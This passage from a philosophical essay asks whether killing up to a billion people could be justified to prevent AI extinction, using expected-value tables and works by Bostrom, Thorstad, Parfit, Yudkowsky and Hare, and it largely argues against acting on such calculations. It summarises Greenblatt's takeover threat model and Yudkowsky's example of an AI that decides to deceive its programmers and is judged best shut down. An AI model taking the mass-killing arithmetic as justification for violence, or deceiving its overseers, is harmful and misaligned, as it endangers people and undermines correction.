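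Ten years later, Bostrom estimated how many lives were at stake in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. He put the figure at 10⁵² or more if humanity spreads through space and most minds run on computers. He assumed that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists.

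On the smaller estimate, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom wrote that one might therefore argue that even the tiniest reduction in risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain. He was comparing two ways to do good, but a consequentialist sees no basic difference between failing to save a billion people and killing them, so the same comparison would apply to a policy that killed a billion.

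Bostrom's calculation for the larger estimate contains a mistake. He gave the figure of 10⁵² lives a 1 percent chance of being right, which leaves an expected 10⁵⁰, and considered reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He valued this reduction at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10²⁰ lives. A reader who posted *Help me understand this expected value calculation* on an online forum could not reproduce that result, and the inputs give 10³⁰. Bostrom's figure is ten billion times too small, yet the mistake doesn't affect his conclusion. That is a reason for caution, because people have little chance of noticing their mistakes when even one this large leaves the conclusion unchanged.

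Bostrom was more careful than readers might infer from the numbers. He proposed a rule called "maxipok", maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, but he called it a rule of thumb and said there were clearly moral ends other than preventing such a catastrophe. He also warned that people could use speculative risks to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties, and that this could increase existential risk overall.

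### What Bostrom counted as devastation

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning they help people. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, but nobody knew this in advance. If they had been easy, a few people in any large city might have been able to destroy it.

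The hypothesis is that technology will eventually reach a level at which such devastation is almost certain, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". The summary *Civilizational vulnerabilities* explains that, in this condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group from doing something that nearly everyone opposes. The other parts of the condition are weak global governance and people's very different motives. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a version for general readers, describes the remedy as "historically unprecedented degrees of preventive policing and/or global governance".

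This would mean surveillance and early arrests, and perhaps a much stronger world authority, rather than mass killing. Bostrom's claim was also conditional. Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that arguing for the hypothesis was not a primary purpose of his paper. Still, anyone who believes the hypothesis has a reason to accept measures they would otherwise consider intolerable.

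*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* also quotes the definition of "civilizational devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent of 8.2 billion people is 1.23 billion. A policy that killed just under a billion people would fall slightly short of the definition by deaths alone, but would meet it if it also wrecked the world economy for long enough. A government that accepted that many deaths would therefore come close to causing the type of event that Bostrom wanted preventive policing to avert.

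### Counting only people alive now

Someone who thinks extinction is likely enough can make a case for the billion threshold by counting only people alive today.

Let N be the number of people alive, 8.2 billion, and D the number the policy kills. The risk of extinction is p0 without the policy and p1 with it. Without the policy, the average number of deaths is N × p0. With it, D people die at once and everyone else faces the remaining risk, so the average is D + (N − D) × p1. The policy saves lives on balance if the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to

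D(1 − p1) < N(p0 − p1).

Suppose first that the policy kills a billion people and removes the risk completely, so that p1 is zero. A billion is about 12 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. If the original risk was below 12 percent, the policy kills more people than it saves in expectation, and it saves even fewer if some risk remains.

The table shows how far a policy that kills a billion people would have to lower the risk from different starting points. The last column gives the average number of those billion who would have lived if the government had done nothing.

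| Extinction risk without the policy | Risk must fall below | Cut needed, in percentage points | Victims who would otherwise have lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no cut is enough | – | 900 million |
| 20% | 8.9% | 11.1 | 800 million |
| 50% | 43.1% | 6.9 | 500 million |
| 95% | 94.3% | 0.7 | 50 million |

The last column shows why the requirement becomes so easy to meet when the risk is high. At a risk of 95 percent, 950 million of the billion victims would probably have died anyway, so the calculation counts only 50 million deaths against the policy. A slightly better chance of survival for the other 7.2 billion people is enough to offset those deaths. At 20 percent, most of the victims would have lived, so the policy has to cut the risk by more than half.

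Some of the estimates of AI risk in the first section are high enough to justify accepting a billion deaths, and others are too low. The expert survey's median of 5 percent would justify at most 410 million deaths, even if the whole 5 percent were a risk of extinction, and only for a policy that worked perfectly. Hinton's estimate of 10 percent is also too low, but his estimate of above 50 percent and MIRI's of above 90 percent are high enough. Two people who agree entirely about ethics can therefore disagree about whether to accept a billion deaths if one thinks the risk is 10 percent and the other thinks it is 20.

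The formula favours the policy in some ways. It assumes that the government knows how many people the policy will kill. D has to include everyone who dies because of the policy, even those who die because a pause delays a cure, and p1 has to include any new danger of extinction that the policy creates, for example by starting a war.

The formula also makes a moral assumption, that killing a person is less serious if that person would probably have died soon. Ordinary morality mostly rejects this. A doctor who kills a patient with a 95 percent chance of dying from cancer has committed murder, and a court would not treat it as a lesser crime because of the prognosis. The formula can give the number of people who would be alive at the end, but a deontologist would object that the victims had a right to whatever chance of survival they had.

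### Adding people not yet born

Now let F be the number of people who will live in the future if humanity survives. Extinction would cost their lives as well as the present ones. The policy would not, provided that the survivors recover and the population returns to its earlier path. The condition becomes

D(1 − p1) < (N + F)(p0 − p1).

With Bostrom's smaller estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, a policy that kills a billion people passes the test if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in ten million, for example from 5 percent to 4.99999 percent.

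The new formula does not limit the deaths to a billion. A reduction in extinction risk of less than one in a million would be enough to justify killing 99 percent of humanity. By this reasoning, anyone who can plausibly claim to lower the risk by a full percentage point may kill nearly everyone alive. The only restriction is that enough people must survive to continue the species, because otherwise the future people would never exist.

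Eliezer Yudkowsky stated almost exactly this restriction when asked on Twitter how many people could be allowed to die to prevent superhuman AI. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, a hostile 2023 essay, quotes his reply. He wanted enough survivors "in close contact to form a viable reproductive population", plus a safety margin and a lasting food supply. He added that there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars. This minimum number of survivors would permit far more than a billion deaths.

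The billion threshold is therefore hard to justify under either way of counting. Someone who counts only present lives should reject it whenever the risk is below 12 percent, while someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives has no reason to stop at a billion. Defending that limit would require a further principle, perhaps that no benefit could justify killing more than a certain share of humanity, and an explanation of why that share is about an eighth.

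But counting large numbers of future lives does not always favour the violent policy. Bostrom argued that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives themselves. The same should be true of killing a billion. If the killing raised the chance of a later nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship by even one in a million, that increase could outweigh all the deaths in the calculation.

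A ban on AI could itself cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never develops the technology it could have. He mentions a stable world regime that blocks further progress as one possible cause. A government that killed a billion people to stop superhuman AI, and then had to suppress computing forever, might prevent extinction but still lose most of the future it meant to protect.

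A Forethought article disputes maxipok, arguing that even people who give overwhelming weight to the far future should not focus only on avoiding existential catastrophe, because many other projects have comparable expected value. If that is right, the survivors' institutions and values matter as well as their survival, and mass killing could easily damage those institutions and values.

### If some people survived a takeover

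All these calculations assume that a hostile AI would kill everyone. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on AI takeover, thinks it might not. He agrees that an AI with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of covering the planet with industry. But he thinks sparing them would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually control.

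A slight preference for human survival might therefore be enough. The AI could have picked up such a preference in training, or it might expect to trade with another powerful party that cares about humans, such as aliens it meets later. Greenblatt estimates about a 70 percent chance that a small motive of this kind exists and is sufficient. The motive would protect people much less during the takeover, when the AI might kill many of them to make victory more certain.

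Combining these possibilities, he guesses that a takeover would cause extinction about 25 percent of the time and would otherwise kill about 35 percent of people on average. The overall expected death toll is then roughly half the population. A commenter on the notes thought the chance that an AI would care about people even a little was no more than 10 to 15 percent, mainly because an AI that had learned to care about them in the right way would probably not have taken over. There is little evidence for either estimate.

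If he is right, the present-lives calculation changes a good deal. Suppose a takeover kills half of humanity on average. A policy that kills a billion people could then save lives on balance only if the risk of takeover is above 24 percent, rather than 12 percent. If the risk is 95 percent, the policy has to lower it to about 80 percent, rather than 94 percent, because more than half of the people it kills would otherwise have survived.

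Greenblatt expects that people who survived an AI takeover would still lose power over what happens next, and that the future would probably be much less good. In Bostrom's terms, that could still be an existential catastrophe. Someone who mainly wants to protect humanity's potential might therefore treat a takeover that kills nobody as nearly as bad as one that kills everyone, but the difference should matter a great deal to someone who wants to save present lives.

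### How many future people there might be

Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives is the number of people the Earth could support if humanity lasted until the planet became uninhabitable. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that this is very different from the number we should expect. He criticizes the arithmetic, while accepting for the sake of argument that future lives count fully and that acts should be judged by their results.

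The first mistake is to overlook how long the risk of extinction must stay low. To reach 10¹⁶ lives, humanity has to survive for ten million centuries. Thorstad calculates that even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires the risk of extinction to be below two in a million in every century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. Bostrom's "tiny" reduction, a millionth of a percentage point over the billion years, therefore requires each century to be about a hundred thousand times safer than they think this one is. People alive today might be able to make their own century safer, but they have little influence over the millionth century from now.

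The second mistake is to forget that people saved from one catastrophe may die in the next. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity will last five centuries on average. According to a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, reducing this century's risk is therefore worth at most five times the value of a single century, which is large but not astronomical.

Thorstad applies the two corrections to a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes to show how much they can matter. On the most favourable of the estimate's three models, the programme would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. Adding a 20 percent background risk per century raises the cost to between $50 and $200. Assuming as well that the programme would lower the risk only in the present century raises it to between $250 and $1,000, which is worse value than good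 global health charities, which save a year of life for roughly $100.

The third mistake is to assume that people will fill all the space available. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and people have generally had fewer children as they have become richer. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 births per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if no catastrophe occurs. Thorstad allows that birth rates could recover, but he thinks even a partial recovery would leave the population far below the Earth's capacity.

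These corrections greatly change the billion threshold. The next table assumes that a policy kills a billion people and removes the AI risk entirely. It shows how high that risk must be for the policy to save more lives than it takes.

| Future lives counted | Basis | AI extinction risk must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | present people only | 12.2% |
| 4 billion | Bostrom's Earth, with 20% risk per century | 8.2% |
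| 25 billion | falling birth rates, with no other catastrophe | 3.0% |
| 100 billion | Bostrom's Earth, with 1% risk per century | 0.9% |
| 10¹⁶ | Bostrom's Earth, with no other catastrophe | 0.00001% |

In the middle rows, accepting a billion deaths is still permissible at risks that many researchers consider realistic. Thorstad's argument therefore doesn't rule out the threshold, but it does restore some limit. With 25 billion future lives, a policy has to reduce the risk substantially, and one that kills ten times as many people needs roughly ten times the benefit.

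Thorstad shows that, in a simple model, a higher risk of extinction in every century makes the future shorter and so makes preventing extinction in any one century less valuable. This is odd, because one might expect people who think extinction is very likely to place the highest value on preventing it. These pessimists can avoid the conclusion by adopting what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

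Believers in AI risk might say that AI is this kind of temporary danger, because superhuman AI could help protect humanity from other threats if researchers learn how to control it. This argument supports a pause that ends in safe AI better than it supports a permanent ban. Under a permanent ban, the knowledge of how to build superhuman AI would remain, and every later generation would have to decide whether to enforce the ban. Thorstad describes reducing existential risk as a problem of coordination between generations for a similar reason. A government that killed a billion people might protect humanity only for its own century and have no way to make later generations continue its policy.

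Thorstad's defence has a gap, though, because a small chance of a vast future can outweigh everything else. If someone finds his criticism convincing but still sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the future will hold 10¹⁶ lives, that possibility alone is worth 10¹³ lives on average. A policy that kills a billion people could then save more lives than it takes, on average, at any AI risk above 0.01 percent.

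### Very small chances

Many people think something must be wrong with an argument of that form. A well-known example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $5 and says that he will otherwise torture trillions of people in a parallel universe. He is almost certainly lying, but if the victim multiplies the tiny chance that he isn't by the trillions of people, paying seems like the better choice. In another example, from Truthdig, somebody warns you that the universe will explode the next time you sneeze, so if expected value settles everything, you should try never to sneeze again.

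The essay uses this against anyone who worries about AI because the stakes are so high. That is fair against someone who admits that catastrophe is extremely unlikely. It is weak against someone who thinks the risk is 10 or 20 percent, since people buy insurance against much less likely events. If only present lives are counted, the argument for the billion threshold works only if the risk is above 12 percent, so it doesn't depend on tiny chances.

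The objection does apply when the argument from 10¹⁶ lives is used to justify a billion deaths for a one in ten million reduction in extinction risk. That trade accepts nearly certain deaths for a benefit that would almost certainly never arrive. Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton, think it reasonable to ignore sufficiently small chances. Someone who ignored chances below one in a million could reject the trade, but they would have to explain why the cut-off is one in a million, the same difficulty Anthony Ellis raised for threshold deontologists. The cut-off also wouldn't rule out a policy that lowered the risk by a percentage point.

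Another reply is that killing a billion people might lower the risk of extinction by one in ten million, but might just as easily raise it by that much, for example by destroying the trust that states need to cooperate against the next danger. Nobody can measure effects of that size. Thorstad makes the related point that if writers on existential risk left at least three important factors out of their models, they have probably overlooked others. An official might then calculate a precise answer but still be guessing whether the policy would do more good than harm, even before considering whether people in that position tend to overestimate the danger.

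Bostrom acknowledged in a note to the 2013 paper that extremely small chances and infinite values raise important unresolved problems for theories that add up good results, and he didn't try to solve them there. Leaving them unsolved matters less when deciding where to donate, because a charity that turns out to be useless only wastes money.

### People who may never exist

Another way to stop the numbers from growing is to deny that unborn people count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived in the year 3000 never exist, so they can't suffer a loss. Extinction would still be terrible for the 8.2 billion people who died, but F drops out of the formula, and the break-even risk for a billion deaths returns to 12 percent.

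Parfit's comparison would also be reversed. The step from peace to a war that kills 99 percent would be about a hundred times worse than the step from there to extinction, and most people apparently already thought the first step was worse. Truthdig takes this side more bluntly, asking who cares whether 10⁵⁸ digital people ever exist. Thorstad mostly doesn't address the question, but grants that the view that creating happy people is morally neutral may prevail even when the number of possible future people is astronomical.

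Parfit thought simple person-affecting views had a serious flaw. In his example, a country chooses a risky form of energy that causes a catastrophe several centuries later. The choice also affects where people live and whom they marry, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. The catastrophe kills many of them. Yet if their lives were worth living until then, the choice was not worse for any of them, because otherwise they would never have been born. Parfit was sure that there must be a moral objection to the choice, but a simple person-affecting view does not provide one. The problem troubled him so much that he wrote that people deciding about nuclear energy should, if possible, not learn of it.

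His example may support the argument about extinction less than it seems to, because the victims of the later catastrophe will exist and can be harmed when it comes. A defender of a revised view could say that we must not harm people who will exist, whoever they turn out to be, but that we owe nothing to people who never will. On this view, the risky energy policy would be wrong, but extinction would not count as a loss of 10¹⁶ lives.

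Parfit was also dissatisfied with the alternative, that only the total amount of happiness matters. It implies that a gigantic population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. He named this the Repugnant Conclusion and wanted a theory that avoided it, which he called "Theory X", but he admitted that he had not found one. Parfit himself therefore thought that the utilitarian reasoning behind the largest estimates of how bad extinction would be was incomplete. His second group, who care more about human achievement than about the sum of happiness, can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but they have no obvious way to say how many deaths that achievement is worth.

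Moral uncertainty can lead to the same problem as the mugging. A person might be 99 percent sure that unborn people do not count, and still calculate that a 1 percent chance that they do is worth 10¹⁴ lives. Bostrom thought it clear that people should take moral uncertainty into account, but he said that exactly how to do so was an open question. If they simply multiply each theory's stakes by the probability that it is true, a theory with large enough stakes will determine the choice, however little they believe it. An official could then order a billion deaths because of a moral view that he or she thinks is almost certainly false.

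## 2008–2022: the case that people should not act on such calculations

The calculations so far take an official's estimates as given. Although Eliezer Yudkowsky fears extinction, he made one of the best-known arguments against acting on such estimates. In October 2008, he argued in several short essays on the blog *Overcoming Bias* that people should sometimes refuse to do something even after concluding that it is right. His main examples are murder, bank robbery and lying, and he mentions AI mostly as a comparison.

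### Corrupted hardware

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky began with the example of revolutionaries, who tend to believe that the current rulers are corrupt and that they themselves would govern better. After they win, power corrupts them too. He suggested that people evolved this way because those who seized power in the sincere belief that it would help the tribe, and then used it to help themselves, left descendants who inherited both tendencies. Because the belief is sincere, people cannot rule out the problem by examining their own motives. Yudkowsky called this running on "corrupted hardware".

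Normally, the fact that an act still seems right after careful thought is some evidence that it is right. But this is weak evidence if the brain also makes harmful acts seem right when they benefit the person doing them. Yudkowsky concluded that people should refuse to murder for the good of the tribe even when the murder would benefit the tribe. He preferred this wording to "even when it seems to benefit the tribe" because people who wanted an exception would answer that in their case the benefit was real.

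Some invented figures show how even a fairly careful person who concludes that a murder is justified can be more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose people consider murdering an innocent person in 10,000 situations, and it would truly be for the best in one of them. They always recognise that one, but in 0.5 percent of the others they wrongly reach the same conclusion. That makes about 50 mistaken conclusions for each correct one, and the people who are mistaken may feel just as sure as the one who is right. Someone who has concluded that a murder is justified therefore has only about a 2 percent chance of being right.

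Philosophers' thought experiments often rule out mistakes by stipulation. In a standard case, a train will kill five people unless someone pushes one person into its path, and everybody knows for certain that this will work. Yudkowsky sketched a reply in which a trustworthy AI should push, but no human can ever be that certain, so the answer does not apply to people. He then admitted that this seemed like a dodge, because people can be forced into real choices of this sort. For example, any legal system will jail some innocent people to jail the guilty, even if nobody writes down how many are acceptable.

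Yudkowsky described the prohibition as consequentialist reasoning "at one meta-level up", not as something true in itself. He imagined creatures who overestimate how much their own gains harm others and so need the opposite rule, that the ends do not prohibit the means. Without it, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. The case for the human rule therefore depends on which way humans tend to err. Someone who thinks humanity is dangerously complacent about AI could claim that our worst errors are failures to act. That may be true of humanity as a whole, but it is no reason to trust a particular person who has convinced himself that he should kill.

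The evolutionary argument is weaker when violence harms the person who commits it. It applies to a government that would gain control of the world's computers by enforcing a ban on AI, but less well to someone who expects to die or go to prison for his actions, although he may still enjoy thinking of himself as a hero. Yudkowsky also appealed to historical statistics about how such reasoning turns out, but gave none.

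### Why not correct for the mistake?

In *Ethical Injunctions*, published a few days later, Yudkowsky gave another reason for distrust. Some kinds of action, which he called black swan bets, occasionally go badly wrong for reasons the person deciding had never considered. A person may get away with one or two before a single disaster wipes out everything he gained. Each bet looked good only because he had left the disaster out of his calculation.

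Yudkowsky argued that when people adjust such a calculation for bias and unknown dangers, the adjustment might be corrupted too. A would-be bank robber could lower his estimate of the benefits and still decide that the robbery was worthwhile. Yudkowsky compared the robber to an AI whose designers have not finished working out its goals. If the AI concludes that it should deceive its programmers, something has probably gone wrong with those goals. The designers would want it to shut down automatically, without first checking whether shutting down was a good idea, because an AI with the wrong goals would probably decide that it wasn't.

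He also noticed that people who think they have outgrown ordinary ethics always seem to want laxer rules. One might expect some of them to want stricter rules, since modern life is more complicated than the world their parents grew up in.

*Protected From Myself*, another of the essays, draws on his own career. People had advised him to win support by exaggerating how soon advanced AI would arrive or how much his project would achieve. He refused, and later discovered that some of his basic ideas were wrong. He could honestly explain to his supporters why he had changed his mind only because he had told them what he really thought before, and they could then decide again whether to help him.

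One man's memories are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might be imagining the benefit. But his point about recovering from mistakes applies even more strongly to killing, because a government that finds its forecast was wrong cannot bring back the people it killed the way it could repeal a tax. Its leaders would also have a strong motive to keep believing the forecast.

### Hare's two levels

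One reader of the "corrupted hardware" essay commented that the British utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare had already discussed the idea extensively. Hare set out his view most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an "archangel" who knows all the facts, thinks instantly and has no bias in his own favour. The archangel does not need moral rules, because he can work out the best act every time. At the other extreme, Hare imagined someone whose human weaknesses are so severe that he can only follow principles learned from others. Real people are somewhere between the two.

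Hare thought people therefore need two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level they follow fairly simple principles, such as not killing or lying, which they have absorbed so thoroughly that they feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level they reason as much like the archangel as they can, to choose which principles to adopt and to decide what to do when principles conflict. Someone under pressure with a personal stake should usually stay at the intuitive level, because their critical thinking is likely to be special pleading.

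Hare's archangel plays much the same part as Yudkowsky's trustworthy AI. Both writers thought that people make mistakes and therefore need a firm rule against killing. But Hare expected critical thinking to take over when principles conflict, and a threat of extinction makes the principle against killing conflict with the principle of protecting people from danger. An official could work through the numbers calmly over several months and say that he was doing what Hare recommended. Yudkowsky's argument makes that defence harder, because if the bias affects reflection itself, the official may only use the extra months to find better excuses.

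Bernard Williams, a critic of Hare's theory, doubted that people could keep its two levels apart. A person who knows that his rule is only a means to good results may struggle to obey it when breaking it seems likely to produce better ones.

### One mistake in a thousand

Even if nobody is biased, harmful acts become likely when many people can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, compared this to an auction. Each bidder guesses what an item is worth and the highest guess wins, so the winner often pays too much. Similarly, if many people can each do something that affects everyone, the person who does it will often be whoever most overestimated its value. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few could do little harm and imported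 a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Suppose 1,000 people could each carry out an act that would do more harm than good. They all want what is best, but each has a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly judging the act worthwhile. Each person therefore has a 99.5 percent chance of holding back. If their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

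1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or about 99 percent.

On average, five people would go ahead, and one is enough to cause the harm if the act is irreversible. Reducing the chance that anyone in the group wrongly goes ahead to 1 percent would require each person to be wrong only about once in 100,000 times.

Bostrom and colleagues used a more general model, in which each person's estimate is the act's true value plus a random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero acts. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 percent chance of a positive estimate. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is about 50 percent. People underestimate the act's value as often as they overestimate it, but the group still leans towards acting because the highest estimate alone determines whether anyone acts.

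A perfectly rational person would allow for this by asking, before doing something that everyone else had declined to do, what the act was likely to be worth given that her own estimate was the most favourable. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if her own estimate of the act's value is above 1, rather than above zero. Few people can make such adjustments reliably, so the paper also suggests social rules, such as deferring to existing laws or holding a majority vote among everyone able to act. Under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", people who lose the vote may go on believing that they are right.

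Someone who planned to kill AI researchers to prevent extinction would be in this position. Many other people share his fear, and nearly all of them have refrained from violence. Some have surely concluded that violence would do more harm than good, even if he thinks they are cowards, and he needs a reason to think that he is a better judge than they are. The same reasoning applies to the companies he wants to stop. If several of them could build superhuman AI, the one least worried about the danger may decide whether it gets built.

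### When people share the same mistake

The 99 percent figure assumes that the errors are independent. If all 1,000 people rely on one forecast and reason from it in the same way, they will be right or wrong together. The next table keeps each person's chance of error at 0.5 percent and changes only how many people share a source.

| How people reach their judgement | Chance that anyone wrongly acts | Average number who act when someone does |
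|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people judge separately | 99.3% | 5 |
| 10 groups of 100, each following one leader | 4.9% | 102 |
| All 1,000 follow one leader | 0.5% | 1,000 |

The average number of wrongful acts is five in every row. When people share a source, mistakes are rarer, but far more people make each one at once.

A popular argument can also raise everyone's chance of error. If a persuasive but mistaken book convinced 60 percent of the 1,000, a majority vote would approve the act. Bostrom and colleagues say that voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. One online commenter imagined a religion whose followers make up 90 percent of the population and take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. They would easily win a vote on that topic, but their majority would reflect only one person's opinion. People who expect AI to cause extinction have often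 learned the argument from the same few writers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached that view independently. The same is true of critics who all repeat one objection.

### The dissidents who were right

Many people we now admire acted against the judgement of almost everyone around them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists several, including Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom. Another is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. On this view, people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and a general principle of conformity would add to it.

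Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas had admitted in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that their principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they called "embarrassing". They offered several explanations. People may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Or people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse usefully pushed them towards acting. Humanity may also have been lucky. If the benefits of different innovations are connected, centuries of invention may resemble one large bet on science that humanity happened to win, rather than thousands of separate bets.

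But these examples offer little support for killing. Petrov declined to pass on a warning that might have led to nuclear war, Schindler and Tubman rescued people, and Galileo published a theory. A rule against killing innocent people to prevent a disaster that others doubt would have left them free to do these things, so it would avoid most of the drawbacks of a general rule against acting alone.

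### Forecasts of catastrophe that failed

The argument from error would be stronger with a reliable count of how often forecasts of catastrophe lead people to do needless harm. No such count seems to exist, but some cases are well documented.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. He wrote that the United States should have helped India sterilise every man with three or more children, and defended this as coercion in a good cause.

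India's population policy was older than Ehrlich's book, but many officials and foreign donors shared his fear. After Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency in 1975, officials set sterilisation quotas and withheld pay and housing from people who refused. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in the year to March 1977, many under pressure. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission, later recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations.

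The predicted famine never came, and it is implausible that the harsh measures prevented it. Voters removed Indira Gandhi in 1977, her successors abandoned the compulsion, and India's population has since more than doubled. Harvests grew faster than the population, largely because farmers adopted more productive varieties of wheat and rice.

*Ethical Injunctions* discusses a harder case, the fear of a German atomic bomb. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded the *Hydro*, a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic programme. When a watchman discovered them, Haukelid said they were escaping from the Gestapo, and the watchman agreed to ignore them. Haukelid considered warning him, but decided this might endanger the mission. The ferry sank, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky thought Germany very likely would not have built a bomb even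 without the sabotage, but he could not bring himself to criticise the decision.

The same fear led the physicist Joseph Rotblat to tell colleagues that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, which helped start Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use its bomb offensively.

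These cases do not show how often such forecasts are wrong, because anyone looking for failures will find some, and a fair count would also include warnings that came true. The Indian case is still the closer parallel to the billion-death threshold. Haukelid was fighting a war that Germany had started, whereas Indian officials imposed definite harm on their own citizens because experts confidently expected a disaster.

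### After FTX

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. One of its largest donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had promised to give away most of his wealth. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

Prominent effective altruists soon restated their limits on doing harm for good ends. On 10 November Evan Hubinger, the safety researcher whose estimate of AI risk appears in the first section, published a post on the movement's forum titled "We must be very clear: fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable", which linked to Yudkowsky's essay on ends and means. The next day William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote that effective altruists who think clearly should strongly oppose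 the idea that the ends justify the means. He cited his book *What We Owe the Future*, published that summer, where he had written that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when this would produce the best outcome.

MacAskill's remark about naive calculations is close to Yudkowsky's argument. MacAskill also added a deontological constraint, which gave effective altruists a reason to refuse to act on their calculations even if they came to trust them.

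*The Dangers of a Little Knowledge*, an essay on the same forum, criticises people who think utilitarianism would justify Bankman-Fried's crimes. It says they wrongly assume that ruthless methods are likely to achieve moral goals better than honest ones, a mistake it calls "naive instrumentalism".

A consequentialist could condemn this fraud fairly easily, because it ruined customers, deprived charities of funding and damaged the movement's reputation. But someone who believes that a killing would prevent extinction has a much larger benefit to weigh against such harms.

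### A ban or a very high bar

If the possibility of error merely lowers the chance that a killing is justified, large enough stakes can outweigh it. The person in the earlier example had a 2 percent chance of being right. Suppose he wants to kill a million people because he believes this will save the other 8.2 billion. A 2 percent chance of saving them would save about 164 million lives on average, far more than the million he would kill. The same calculation would count against killing a billion people, unless he included future lives.

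That calculation ignores the possibility that, if he is wrong, the killing could make extinction more likely. If there are 50 mistaken judgements for each correct one, the mistakes cancel the benefit of the correct act even if each does only a fiftieth as much damage. Adding future lives does not help his case, because they increase the damage and the benefit alike. This is a much better argument for refusing, although it still depends on estimates of how often people err and how much damage they do.

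Yudkowsky was ambivalent about such rules. In *Ethical Injunctions* he doubted that he could endorse a rule that held in every possible state of knowledge, because "the universe isn't kind enough". His sympathy for Haukelid fits that doubt. The essay's sample rule was never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, yet Haukelid sank the ferry of a watchman who had just helped him.

In *Prices or Bindings?*, published the next day, Yudkowsky came closer to a categorical prohibition. He contrasted treating ethical rules as prices, which lets people break them when the benefit is large enough, with treating them as bindings, which people must keep whatever the consequences. He gave the example of a serial killer who confesses to a Catholic priest only because he knows that priests never reveal confessions. If priests made an exception for serial killers, they would lose the chance to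 talk him out of killing again. Likewise, if other people know that you would lie to save the world, they will have no reason to believe you when the world is at stake. Yudkowsky wrote that unless he would keep some of his ethics even then, he had none.

The priest's rule works because other people know about it and rely on it. A rule against killing can work in a similar way. AI companies and governments can negotiate with people who fear extinction only if they trust those people not to turn to murder when they become frightened enough. An exception for extinction would destroy that trust, since extinction is what these people fear. This argument supports a public rule without exceptions, but it does not prove that a secret killing that nobody would ever trace to a cause is wrong. Yudkowsky would have to reply that a person who expects to keep such a secret is probably making another mistake.

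Together, the essays support a rule against killing that is absolute in practice, even though a justified exception might exist in theory. A person deciding whether to kill should refuse to look for an exception, because he cannot reliably tell a justified one from the far more common cases where killing only seems justified. Elizabeth Anscombe would have found this position too weak, because it makes the wrongness of murder depend on how well people judge.

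### Whether institutions are exempt

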